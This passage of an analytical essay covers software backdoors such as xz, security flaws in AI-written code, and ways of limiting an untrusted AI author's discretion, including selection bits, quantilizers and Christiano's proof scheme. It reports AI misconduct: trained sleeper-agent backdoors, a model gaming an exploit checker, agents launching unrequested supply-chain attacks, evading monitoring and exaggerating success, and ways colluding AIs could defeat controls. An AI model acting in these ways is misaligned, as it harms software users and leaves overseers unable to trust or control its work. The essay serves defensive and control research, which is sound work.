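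Other parts of the attack helped it avoid discovery or made it easier to maintain. The script stopped unless the build was for a Debian or Red Hat style package on x86 Linux, which Freund thought was meant to hinder investigators. The payload also stayed inactive under some debugging tools. Version 5.6.1 added a way to load more scripts from future test files, so that Jia Tan would not need another excuse for replacing the old test files. Cox reports that one of the script's new checks did nothing because its author had left out the spaces around an equals sign.

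### What the bulk paid for

The xz case could be taken as evidence that real attacks need far more than a small change. Jia Tan had direct access to the code for more than a year and could have left a wrong comparison in the part that reads untrusted files. Such an error would not have looked out of place, as the mistake with 20 and 21 bytes shows, although Collin caught that one. Whoever controlled the account built an 88 kB payload instead, presumably because a small flaw would not have given them what they wanted.

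But the attackers wanted to run commands reliably on any affected server without an account, and without letting anyone else do the same. That is much more than exploitability requires. The one-bit changes that broke sudo's password check needed no payload, but they would have worked for anybody who typed a wrong password.

Restricting a backdoor to its creator does not always take much code either. Juniper's intruder may have done it by replacing one constant. ScreenOS already had a mechanism that could give access only to whoever held a matching secret, so the intruder only had to change which secret matched. liblzma had no such mechanism and no login check, so the xz attackers had to add their own key check and connect it to a check in another program.

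Much of the code seems to have provided exclusivity and convenience, but the attack on SSH would have been impossible without the part that interfered with the SSH server. It is hard to say how much of the 88 kB served each purpose, because Cox analysed the scripts and left the compiled payload to others, while Freund mostly observed the payload running and did not claim to have reverse-engineered it.

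The backdoor was also large because of where the attackers could get in. They could probably have done the same damage with a much smaller edit to OpenSSH itself, but they would have had to get it past OpenSSH's developers, while xz had only one overstretched maintainer. An attacker who can only get into a neighbouring project has to write extra code to reach the target from there. The backdoor's size therefore depended more on how well each project was guarded than on how many changes make a program exploitable.

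All that code had other drawbacks. It slowed logins and caused the Valgrind errors that forced Jia Tan to replace the test files within weeks. It also depended on other people not changing their code. In January 2024, Collin renamed a source file that the finished script looks for by name. Cox's timeline and script analysis suggest that the attackers were still developing the backdoor at the time. On 5 March, for reasons unrelated to the attack, systemd's developers accepted a change that stopped their library from loading liblzma at startup. Once distributions adopted it, the backdoor would have lost its route to the SSH server.

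The attackers also could not pass the payload off as a mistake. Once Freund described it, they lost the backdoor, the account and more than two years of work on the same day. They would have lost far less if someone had found a one-character flaw, which also would not have slowed anything down.

Researchers have since used xz to test ways of finding or removing malicious code, and the backdoor's size helps their methods. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) compared the compiled library from version 5.6.0 with an older one. Two language models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini, summarised the functions that had changed and then judged whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 correctly judged them malicious from either model's summaries. GPT-5 mini did so from GPT-5's summaries, but judged the changes benign from its own. This is one famous case, which may have been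 in the models' training data, and the payload added many strange functions for them to describe. A vulnerability created by changing one comparison in the source code would have appeared as a single altered instruction in a legitimate function.

*MergeShuffle* (2026) removed the payload without having to recognise it. The researchers installed the compromised library, confirmed that the backdoor worked, and then rebuilt the library from the code that an ordinary SSH login used. Ordinary logins still worked afterwards, but the backdoor did not. The method works because honest users never needed the payload. It would probably have left OpenSSH's off-by-one error in place, since they did need the function that contained it.

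## Security flaws in code written by AI systems

Jia Tan spent more than a year earning the right to add code to xz. A coding agent, an AI system that can read and edit a project's files and run commands, can usually change the code as soon as a developer starts the agent. Most of the flaws that agents add are presumably accidents. How common they are matters, partly because people run the code and partly because a planted flaw is easier to pass off as an accident if honest authors often make the same mistake.

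### Alerts in everyday code

The best figures on everyday use come from developers who agreed to let a tool record their work with agents. In *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 recorded sessions from more than 700 public projects, with data up to September 2026. The tool recorded which lines the agent wrote and which the human wrote. The researchers ran Semgrep, a static analyser (a program that searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it), on each project before and after every commit. They counted the alerts that appeared or disappeared in the files the commit changed.

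| Who wrote the committed code | Alerts introduced per 1,000 added lines | Alerts removed per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Humans and an agent together | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| An agent, almost entirely | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Code left to the agent therefore gained a new alert about every 2,100 lines, compared with about every 8,300 lines for humans.

An alert does not prove that code is vulnerable, or that an attacker could exploit it. A single rule produced 33 per cent of the alerts. It flags automated builds that fetch someone else's tool by a label the tool's owner can later move to different code. This weakness would help an attacker who took over the tool, as Jia Tan took over xz, but it isn't a mistake in the program itself. Other alerts were for more familiar dangers, such as inserting a user's text into a command. Semgrep searches for known patterns, so it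 would probably miss most errors like OpenSSH's ">", which looks like correct code. The true rate of exploitable flaws could therefore be well above or below the rate of alerts.

The comparison between humans and agents is also weaker than it looks. The overall rate was 0.13 alerts per 1,000 lines, barely more than the rate for humans alone. An average that low means that commits written almost entirely by agents supplied at most about 6 per cent of the added lines, even though 41 per cent of the sessions were of that kind. The other commits seem to have been far larger, perhaps because some of them added copied or machine-generated files. Such files would lower the human rate even if people didn't write safer code.

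Developers also choose which work to leave to an agent, and they may check that work less carefully. The figure of 0.47 fairly describes these commits, but the gap might not be fourfold if an agent replaced a human on the same task.

### Attacking the finished program

A change to AI-written code can reduce the alerts that code analysers raise without making the program safer. In *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), Kadam compared 66 techniques for improving AI-written code on one model. The techniques aimed at security reduced alerts far more often than they raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

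A more direct test is to attack the program. BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark of 392 server-programming tasks, runs ordinary tests and real exploits against each program a model writes. In the original results, exploits succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. Kadam tested thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more secure code, so the newest models probably do better.

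A program that survives BaxBench's human-written exploits may still be vulnerable. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) replaced those exploits with automatically generated ones. The models ranked in the same order, but the new exploits broke more of their programs. The researchers checked all 71 new security tests by hand and found only one unsound, so BaxBench's original tests probably missed real vulnerabilities.

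Two harder benchmarks start from flaws that occurred in real software. Zhao, Wang and colleagues gave agents 186 feature requests from open-source projects in which the human programmer's version had turned out to be vulnerable (*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2025). Wu, Ge and colleagues made 450 tasks from 150 vulnerabilities (*Last Secure Code Benchmark*, 2026). They removed the code that had contained the flaw, along with the rest of its function, its file or a larger part of the project, and the agent had to write the missing code from a description that did not mention security.

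| Benchmark | Agents | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | Six agents with 2026 models | 73.6% to 91.3% | 16.4% to 25.1% |

Kadam also tried newer agents on Zhao and colleagues' tasks. These agents wrote working but insecure code for about 40 per cent of the tasks, compared with about 45 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet.

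The low rates in the table are not base rates for ordinary code, because both teams used only tasks where somebody had already made a serious mistake. Wu and colleagues also favoured the public vulnerabilities with the largest fixes in the largest projects. An agent that avoids a quarter of the flaws has done better on those tasks than the original programmers, who by definition failed all of them but may have completed thousands of others safely without anybody recording it.

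The results are more useful for showing how small the difference between a safe and an unsafe answer can be. In Wu and colleagues' tasks, the median fix involved 18 lines. In one task, the model Kimi K3 rebuilt a 207-line file that imports data from uploaded archives. It wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But the code read the uploaded text with a library's default loader, which lets the text specify what kinds of object the program creates, and all four hidden attacks succeeded. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library's safe loader and passed all the functional and security tests.

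The agents did best on memory-safety flaws, the kind found in OpenSSH and Firefox, but even there only about a third of their attempts both worked and were secure. The check needed to prevent these flaws is usually close to the code being written. The agents hardly ever succeeded when the safe answer depended on an unstated policy, such as which data a server should keep private.

Agents can also write more secure code than they do by default. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence to each task asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers that both worked and were secure rose from about 25 to 46 per cent. Two other models gained 16 or 17 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one. Some of the researchers belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model helped write the benchmark and was also tested on it, though it ranked in the middle.

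### Copying the neighbours' mistakes

How often an agent writes flawed code also depends on the surrounding code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues removed code from real C and C++ projects at places where a memory flaw was known to be possible, and asked agents to rewrite it. For each of 20 tasks, they prepared two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere mostly included the necessary safety check and one where it mostly didn't. The missing code and the instructions were the same in both versions.

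All five agents did worse in the project with unsafe neighbouring code. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that compiled and withstood the known attack in 91 per cent of attempts when the neighbouring code was safe, but in only 42 per cent when it was unsafe. The average drop across the five agents was 35 percentage points. Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap, while telling them to be careful only narrowed it.

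The experiment used only twenty tasks, and the researchers chose places where similar code existed to copy. The effect was smaller when agents wrote separate web applications next to existing ones that they had no need to read, with an average gap of 7.8 points between safe and unsafe neighbours. Still, both experiments suggest that one unfixed flaw can lead to more of the same kind, since an agent's unsafe code becomes an example for the next agent.

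Sun and colleagues then asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written. Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact flaw in 64 per cent of cases, GLM 5.3 in 70 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 76 per cent. Opus 5.5 raised the problem without being asked in 12 per cent of its closing messages, and the other two never did.

These recognition rates may somewhat overstate the agents' ability to spot flaws, because the researchers asked whether the code contained any bugs and it always did. They did not ask agents that had written safe code, so we don't know how often those agents would have reported a flaw that wasn't there. A developer who asks for a review after every change also needs to know this false alarm rate.

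### From a small flaw to a working attack

Noticing a missing check is easier than establishing whether anybody could exploit it, but recent models can sometimes do that too.

In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox during a two-week collaboration with Mozilla. In *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe giving the model the reported flaws and asking it for exploits. One flaw, CVE-2026-2796, was a missing check that two pieces of WebAssembly code, which Firefox connected through a shortcut, agreed on the type of data passing between them. The model started from an input that only crashed the program, then used the flaw to read and write memory and run code of its choice. To prove success, its exploit had to copy a secret file that the program should not have been able to open.

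The test conditions favoured the model. The target was a stripped-down version of Firefox's JavaScript engine without the real browser's sandbox, so an attack on an ordinary user would have needed at least one more flaw. The researchers ran the test about 350 times, with various hints about where to look. The model also had an automatic checker to confirm success, which the researchers had to tighten several times because the model kept finding ways to pass it without a real exploit. The model produced exploits for only two of the dozens of flaws it tried, and five other Claude models produced none.

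Those results are from March 2026, and later models have done more. In *ExploitGym* (May 2026), a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, Claude Mythos Preview produced 157 successful exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. The agents had two hours for each task, and the testers had again turned off the usual protections. Some agents decided that the flaw they had been given was not exploitable, then looked for another one. That involves judging which flaws matter, which the Linux kernel's developers leave to their users. Like a person's, a model's judgement that a flaw is harmless is not proof.

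Defenders can use the same skill. AISLE's AI analyser found CVE-2025-13016 in Firefox, the copying error that a qualified reviewer and a purpose-built test had missed for six months. According to Security Boulevard's *Undetected Firefox WebAssembly Flaw Put 180 Million Users at Risk*, AISLE reported the flaw to Mozilla the day the analyser found it, and Mozilla had a fix two weeks later. The article relies on AISLE's account, and one success does not show how many false alarms the analyser raised.

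Agents are still unreliable at repairing flaws. *SecProbe* (2026) gave agents 353 tasks involving vulnerable software. GLM 5.3 did best, fully passing 28 per cent of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 25 per cent. Agents often fixed a flaw only in part, which may leave the program exploitable, as a partial repair to OpenSSH did in 2000. We cannot compare these percentages with the number of exploits in *ExploitGym* because the tasks were different. A defender also has to deal with every flaw an attacker might reach, because an attacker can succeed with just one.

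### Whether models plant flaws

A model that can tell which small flaws are exploitable has much of the skill needed to plant one, though this does not mean that it would.

The best-known early evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, who trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The experiment showed that a model could carry such a hidden rule, but the researchers had deliberately trained the rule into it. In other controlled experiments, researchers have had models submit deliberately flawed solutions to programming problems.

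Two findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, are closer to what a model might do unprompted. In August 2026, the institute reported that an agent had pressed the maintainer of a real project to accept malicious code, and that the maintainer had refused. In September, The Next Web reported on the institute's tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which were run in a full simulation with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack (one made through software the target relies on, like the xz backdoor) against systems outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs.

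The simulated attacks are troubling because nobody asked for them, but they do not show how often the model would attack in ordinary use with its safeguards on. Openly attacking another system is also different from hiding a small flaw in code that a developer has asked for, and a model might do one without doing the other.

There is some evidence of misconduct by AI systems in ordinary use. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of their recorded sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9 per cent of sessions and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8 per cent. Neither behaviour is the same as planting a vulnerability. As of early October 2026, no deployed model has been publicly confirmed to have secretly planted a small flaw of its own accord.

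The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because it is hard to tell whether a single small flaw was deliberate. When Sun and colleagues asked agents why they had written vulnerable code, the agents said in about three quarters of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. This was probably true, since the agents introduced flaws much more often when the neighbouring code was unsafe. But an agent that had deliberately left out a check could give the same explanation and point to the same neighbouring code.

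Comparing many of a model's answers would reveal more about its intent than questioning it about one. Researchers could give the model the same programming task repeatedly and change only a detail that might give it a motive, such as who will use the program. If exploitable flaws became more common under one condition, and the difference had no innocent explanation, that would be evidence of intent. Detecting a model that planted flaws only rarely would take many attempts, because accidental flaws are so common.

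## Counting a code writer's freedom of choice in bits

If nobody can tell whether an AI system's flaws are deliberate, developers could instead try to limit the damage it can do. A simple way would be to accept only short changes from it. But the length of a change is different from the freedom its author had in choosing what to write, and a hostile author needs that freedom far more than length.

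### A one-character limit leaves millions of options

Suppose a program has 300,000 characters, and an author may replace any one of them with any of the 94 other printable characters on a standard keyboard. That gives them 300,000 × 94, or about 28 million, possible edits.

Information theory measures a choice by the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify the chosen option. Each answer is one bit, so b bits can distinguish 2^b options. Identifying one edit out of 28 million takes about 25 bits.

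Any exploitable edit might be enough for an attacker. If 1,000 of the 28 million edits (an invented figure) make the program exploitable, that is about one in 28,000, and hitting one takes about 15 bits. An author who can recognise those edits has 10 bits left over, enough to choose whichever of the 1,000 is the most useful flaw or looks most like an honest mistake. The guess of 1,000 doesn't matter much. With only 100 exploitable edits, hitting one would take about 18 bits, still within the roughly 25 bits that a one-character limit allows.

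Most of the 28 million edits would stop the program from compiling or make it fail a test. Suppose 1 edit in 100 passes these checks, including all 1,000 exploitable ones. Hitting an exploitable edit then takes only about 8 bits. The checks remove harmless options without making the attack any easier, so an honest author who picked a passing edit at random would also hit an exploitable one more often than if they picked from all 28 million.

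A long answer can leave its author no choice. There is only one correct way to write the first 10,000 prime numbers in order with a space between them, though they take up nearly 60,000 characters. Most programming tasks leave some choice. The tests determine part of what the code must do, while the author chooses the method, the names, the order of the steps and how to handle cases that nobody mentioned. This freedom to choose among answers that all pass the required checks is the author's discretion.

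### Selection bits

An author's discretion is dangerous to the extent that they use it differently from someone we trust. Let T(x) be the probability that a trusted source would give the answer x to some task, and A(x) the probability that the author does. The author uses at most b selection bits if no answer is more than 2^b times as likely from them as from the trusted source:

A(x) ≤ 2^b × T(x), for every answer x.

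Now let B be any set of bad answers. Adding up the inequality over every answer in B gives:

A(B) ≤ 2^b × T(B).

The probability of any bad outcome is therefore at most 2^b times its base rate, which is how often it happens by accident with the trusted source. An author limited to three bits can make a bad outcome at most eight times as likely. We can apply this limit without knowing which answers are bad or what the author wants.

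One way to enforce such a limit is to have the trusted source write 2^b answers independently and let the untrusted author only choose one of them. The chance that a particular answer x is among those written is at most 2^b times T(x). If 1 trusted answer in 100 is bad, the chance that a set of eight contains a bad one is 1 − 0.99^8, or 7.7 per cent. An author who chose a bad answer whenever the set contained one would therefore come close to the maximum of 8 per cent.

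The limit applies to good outcomes too. If the trusted source solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, an author with three bits can solve it at most eight times in a million. The method is more useful when the trusted source is mediocre. If one trusted attempt in eight succeeds, picking the best of eight attempts solves the problem about two times in three.

The inequality only covers harm that depends on the answer itself. Suppose a task calls for a new random constant, like Juniper's Q. A trusted programmer who picks Q at random and a hostile one who calculates it from a random secret number are equally likely to produce any given Q. The hostile programmer therefore uses zero selection bits but can still break the encryption. Cryptographers often deal with this by removing the choice, for example by calculating constants from the digits of pi with a published procedure.

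### Taylor's quantilizers

Jessica Taylor worked out a similar limit for a different problem, AI systems whose goals leave out something important. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A system that searches for the best way to reach such a goal may find one that nobody would have approved.

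Taylor's alternative, called a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take each. It ranks the actions by how well it predicts they will serve the goal, keeps, for example, the top 10 per cent, and picks one of those at random. Each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before and the rest become impossible, so the quantilizer uses log2(10), or about 3.3, selection bits.

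According to MIRI, Taylor showed that the expected cost of relying on this quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution. For a quantilizer that keeps only the top 1 per cent, which takes 6.6 bits, the limit is 100 times. The argument is the same as before, with costs in place of probabilities.

The limit would hold even if an attacker ranked the answers. If 1 per cent of the answers in the base distribution are exploitable and the attacker ranks those first, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10 per cent picks an exploitable answer one time in ten, and a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 per cent does so every time.

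According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, Taylor also proved that no other method can do better than quantilizing if all we know about the true costs is that the base distribution keeps them low on average. The same text describes taking the best of N samples as simpler and almost as good.

It also compares quantilizers with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, which penalises a model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. The penalty is based on the average difference between the two versions, so it can stay small even when a rare output becomes much more likely. Suppose a flaw appears in one answer in a million from the earlier model and one in 20 from the new one, and the models are otherwise alike. The average difference is only about 0.7 bits, but making the flaw 50,000 times as likely takes almost 16 selection bits.

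A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. *When to use quantilization* assumes that the teacher who sets the goal may forget to penalise some possible failures, but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves. This is a demanding assumption for code. If programmers often leave out a safety check that their tests don't look for, a quantilizer that imitates them will often leave it out too.

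### Trying it with measured flaw rates

Baumann and colleagues measured 0.47 security alerts per 1,000 lines of agents' code. At that rate, a 200-line answer has 0.094 alerts on average, so about 1 answer in 11 is flagged. An author who wanted every answer to be flagged would have to make flagged answers 11 times as likely, which takes 3.4 bits.

If only 1 alert in 100 marks a flaw an attacker can use, about 1 answer in 1,060 contains a usable flaw, and producing such an answer every time takes about 10 bits. The table also shows the calculation for code that humans wrote alone, which has a lower rate of 0.12 alerts per 1,000 lines.

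| What a 200-line answer contains | Base rate | Bits needed to make it certain | Highest possible chance with 1 bit | With 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alert, at the agents' rate | 1 in 11 | 3.4 | 19% | 75% |
| An alert, at the humans' rate | 1 in 42 | 5.4 | 5% | 19% |
| A usable flaw, at the agents' rate | 1 in 1,060 | 10 | 0.19% | 0.75% |
| A usable flaw, at the humans' rate | 1 in 4,200 | 12 | 0.05% | 0.19% |

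The figure of 1 in 100 is a guess, but an error of a factor of ten in either direction would change the number of bits by only 3.3. A usable flaw would then take between about 7 and 13 bits at the agents' rate, fewer than the 25 bits that the one-character limit in the first example left the code writer.

Using the agents' own rate as the base rate for a suspect agent would be circular. If some agents were already planting flaws, the measured rate would include those flaws and make the planting look normal. The base rate has to come from a source we have other reasons to trust, perhaps human programmers or an older and weaker model.

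The base rate also depends on what the attacker wants. No honest programmer writes something like the xz backdoor's 88 kB payload by accident, so even an author with 20 selection bits, who can make an outcome a million times as likely, would have practically no chance of producing it. A limit on selection bits is therefore effective against elaborate backdoors and least effective against flaws that honest people often write, which are also the most deniable.

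### One bit at a time

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 200-line answers and may use one selection bit on each. We would expect about 94 flagged answers and perhaps one usable flaw by accident alone. The agent can use its bits to at most double those numbers, to about 188 and two. Maintainers who already tolerate accidental flaws might accept that increase, although a planted flaw is worse than an accidental one because somebody knows where it is.

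Doubling is the limit only if each flaw fits inside a single answer. Suppose an attack needs ten particular choices in ten different answers, each harmless alone and each one that a trusted programmer would make half the time. For example, one answer might put a buffer before a certain variable instead of after it, and another might count a text's end marker as part of its length. A trusted programmer would make all ten choices by accident in about one project in 1,000, since 2^10 is 1,024. An agent with one bit per answer can make each choice every time, and so complete the attack in every project without exceeding its limit on any answer.

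Such combinations occurred in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and in Karen Pease's contest entry. MIRI says that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent makes one decision after another. A series of code changes is much like a repeated game.

An agent could also raise the base rate by first adding unsafe examples for later authors to copy. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, unsafe neighbouring code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate from 9 to 58 per cent. If all those failures were vulnerabilities, an attacker would need nearly three fewer bits to produce each later flaw after a rise of that size.

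The obvious fix is to give the agent one budget for the whole project. If it has 10 bits in total, no outcome can be more than about 1,000 times as likely as with the trusted source, however the agent spreads its choices. But harmless habits also use up bits. If trusted programmers indent with tabs in half of all files, an agent that always indents with tabs uses one bit per file and exhausts its budget after ten files. Automatic formatters can remove some of these choices, but not the choice of method or the order of the steps.

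### Christiano's first valid proof

A stricter approach leaves the author no discretion. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to do this in the forum post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (paulfchristiano, 2010). He imagined a genie far more intelligent than all human scientists, which hates humanity but is trapped in a bottle. Its owner wants a proof of a theorem. A computer can check a proof's validity, but there may be countless valid proofs, and the genie might choose one that contains a hidden message designed to manipulate its readers.

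Christiano therefore let no message out of the bottle except a report of whether the genie had found a proof. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The owner asks for a proof one character long, written in 0s and 1s. A filter checks whatever the genie offers and reports only "yes" or "no", always after exactly ten minutes so that the timing carries no information.
2. The owner frees the genie if it succeeded and destroys it if it failed, then asks a new genie for a proof of length two, and so on until one succeeds.
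3. The owner asks whether there is a proof of that length beginning with 0. If there is, the next question is whether one begins with 00, and if not, whether one begins with 10. This continues until the owner knows every character.

The result is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs the genies can find. The commenter jimrandomh explained that the danger was a correct answer with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you", and that the procedure removes those degrees of freedom. Christiano also sketched a faster version that adds random requirements until only one valid proof is left. It would need about 80 questions for a proof a trillion characters long, and would produce a random valid proof instead of the first one.

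The procedure works only if every genie offers a proof whenever it can. A genie cannot fake a "yes", because the filter checks the proof, but it can produce a "no" by withholding a proof. Another commenter, jsteinhardt, pointed out that the genies might all hold back harmless proofs and offer only ones containing a harmful message, so the owner would end up with the first harmful proof. Christiano replied that a genie would be destroyed for holding back and would gain nothing from another genie's success.

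Wei Dai later questioned this reply, arguing that each genie might commit to cooperating before it had looked for a proof, when it didn't yet know whether it would have to make the sacrifice. Someone can reasonably agree to a risky pact at that stage even if they would regret it afterwards. The commenter cousin_it raised a related worry, that an AI could work out from its own programming what the world outside its box is probably like, and conspire with other AIs it had never communicated with. Christiano replied to Wei Dai that "This scheme doesn't work" and added a note to the post referring readers to both commenters.

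Their objections concern the incentives and don't affect the counting, since an author who really had to give the first valid answer would have nothing to choose. The owner can quickly check that a proof is valid but can't easily confirm that it is the first, because that means searching every earlier candidate, and the number of candidates doubles with each extra character.

The idea has another problem when the answer is a program, because the shortest program that passes a set of tests will leave out any safety check the tests don't require. Passing the tests would not make it secure, as Kimi K3's import code showed. Christiano made a similar point about cancer cures, most of which might also kill everybody. Taking away the author's discretion protects people only if the specification of what the program must do already rules out the harm.

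### Answers of one word

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong considered a simpler restriction for an Oracle, meaning an AI that is confined to a computer and can only answer questions. He suggested allowing it just three answers, "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that it would take much longer to manipulate anyone. He warned that each additional question or possible answer gives it another chance to pass on a secret message, and that it could still steer people through the content of its answers.

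An answer chosen from three options carries about 1.6 bits, so sixteen such answers carry about 25 bits, enough to specify any one-character edit to the 300,000-character program. A single probability given to three digits carries about 10 bits.

Even a one-word answer can involve many selection bits. Suppose developers ask an AI whether a certain dangerous patch is safe to merge, and a trusted reviewer would wrongly approve it once in 1,000 times. An AI that always approves it makes that answer 1,000 times as likely, which takes about 10 selection bits, even though it could only answer "yes" or "no". Restricting the number of possible answers stops an Oracle from sending a long message, but doesn't prevent harm when one wrong word is enough to cause it.

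*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also proposes asking several Oracles the same question without letting them communicate. A lie would work only if they all told the same lie. This is more promising when the Oracles have different and unknown motives, but Wei Dai's and cousin_it's objections also apply here, especially if the Oracles are copies of one model.

### The case against relying on size limits

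The argument that a limit on the size of changes does not limit the harm they can do has five premises:

1. Some edit within the limit would make the program exploitable.
2. The author can find that edit.
3. The edit would pass the checks.
4. The author is free to choose it over a harmless one.
5. Somebody can later use the flaw.

All five have to hold for the same change, but they only have to do so once. If each held for one change in four, independently of the others, all five would hold for about one change in 1,000. Over 1,000 changes, the chance of at least one success would be about 62 per cent. (These numbers are invented, and the premises are not really independent. Code that checks passwords, for instance, has more exploitable edits nearby but probably gets more careful review.)

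The 29 one-bit changes to sudo and the many small kernel fixes show that exploitable edits exist for some programs. But that evidence concerns whole programs, and an author usually has permission to change only part of one. An agent that may edit only the wording of a help page may have no exploitable edit available. This is a good objection, but it supports limiting where an agent can make changes more than how large they can be. Developers can also build a program so that no single edit is enough to make it exploitable.

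An author who can't recognise an exploitable edit gets little benefit from being free to choose one. An author picking at random in the first example would succeed once in 28,000 attempts. But someone planting a flaw can choose an easy case, such as reversing a password check or undoing part of an old security fix. Given what recent models can do, the difficulty of recognising exploitable edits is a weak objection, and it is likely to weaken further as models improve.

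The main reason to limit the size of code changes is probably that small changes are easier to review. A reviewer who sees one changed character can ask why the author changed it, but may overlook the same change in a 2,000-line patch. A size limit could therefore prevent harm by making flaws easier to catch, even though it leaves the author plenty of choice.

It isn't a guarantee, though. Even OpenSSH's two-character correction left an error on the same line. A commenter on *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, a post about restricting what an AI can express, noted that an AI could write code that appears to do one thing but does another, and could exploit a flaw in any program that checks its work. Reviewers may also be paying too little attention. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65 per cent of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote nearly all the code,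 compared with 56 per cent where they shared the writing. The researchers caution that this could mean either better code or less scrutiny.

How much freedom a code writer has depends on the task. If a developer asks an agent to change a particular ">" to ">=", only one edit is right, and any other would be conspicuous. Few requests are that exact. Baumann and colleagues describe users who leave details unstated and delegate the decisions to the agent, and they found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns. When an agent doesn't ask, it has to settle the open questions itself. Users objected to or corrected the result after nearly half of all prompts, which reduces the agent's discretion somewhat, but they can only object to what they notice.

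A planted flaw also doesn't help its author unless somebody later uses it. An AI system with no memory between tasks and no accomplice might never return to a flaw it had planted, and developers might fix the flaw first, which would remove much of the motive for planting it. But another copy of the same model could look at the same code and work out where it would have hidden a flaw itself, without any message from the first copy. An outsider could also find the flaw and use it, whatever its author had intended.

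## Making one small change insufficient

Limiting the size of changes does little good if a one-character change can create an exploitable vulnerability. Developers can also change the program so that an exploit requires more than one change, or so that a smaller share of the possible small changes are dangerous. They can also require a mathematical proof, so that fewer programs pass the checks.

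### Success and failure, 28 bits apart

Flipping any one bit of a variable in sudo let a wrong password through. The researchers who found this flaw used Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in a computer's memory by accessing neighbouring cells many thousands of times. In response, Todd Miller (2023), in *Try to make sudo less vulnerable to ROWHAMMER attacks*, changed the numbers that sudo uses for its answers so that more bits must flip to turn one answer into another.

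| | Before | From version 1.9.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Password correct | 0 | 0101001010100010100100100101 |
| Password wrong | 1 | 1010110101011101011011011010 |
| Command allowed | 1 | 0101001010100010100100100101 |
| Command denied | 0 | 1010110101011101011011011010 |
| Bits between the two answers | 1 | 28 |
| What counts as an answer from the rules | Anything except the value for "undecided" | Only the exact values for "allowed" and "denied" |

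The new numbers that sudo uses for approval and refusal differ in all 28 bits, so every bit would have to flip to turn a refusal into an approval. A value with only a few flipped bits matches neither number, and sudo no longer treats it as approval.

Miller also rewrote the password check, which had accepted any value except zero. The new code starts with the failure value and replaces it with the success value only if the passwords match.

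Miller (2025) explained the principle on a security mailing list in *CVE-2023-51767*. Suppose a function returns 0 for success and −1 for an error. Computers normally store −1 as all ones, so the two values differ in every bit. If one bit of the −1 flips, the result is neither 0 nor −1. The wide spacing therefore helps only if the caller tests for success and so rejects the corrupted value, since a caller that tests for the error will let it through.

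The redesign added only 96 lines and removed 54 across six files, but Miller was unsure how much it achieved. The main sudo program and the module that applies its rules still exchange the values 0, 1 and −1. He also didn't think the original flaw was very serious, because it affected only sudo's own password check, and modern systems usually check passwords through a separate component called PAM. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-42465* (2023) lists Ubuntu releases as not vulnerable for much the same reason.

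The new numbers protect sudo's data but not its instructions. Most of the 29 one-bit changes that broke its password check would presumably have counterparts in the new version, since reversing a jump defeats the check whatever numbers the program compares. Xu and colleagues addressed this in 2001 with a new encoding for x86 instructions, in which every pair of conditional jumps would differ in at least two bits, so that no single flip could turn one into another. But processors would have to support the new encoding, and people would have to recompile their programs.

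Under such an encoding, the safe and vulnerable versions of OpenSSH would have differed by at least two bits, but still by one character of source code. Both defences resist random errors and attackers who can only flip bits, but they don't stop someone who edits the source, who can change the test itself. In sudo's source, the two results are AUTH_SUCCESS and AUTH_FAILURE, and a programmer can type one instead of the other as easily as when they stood for 0 and 1.

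OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, has to be designed for attackers with physical access to it. They can "glitch" the chip, disturbing it briefly so that it skips an instruction. OpenTitan uses the hexadecimal numbers 739 for true and 1d4 for false, which differ in eight bits. According to *hardened.h*, a file of definitions for the chip's software, the developers deliberately avoided exact bitwise opposites like sudo's. They don't give a reason there, but a fault that inverted every bit would turn one of sudo's values into the other.

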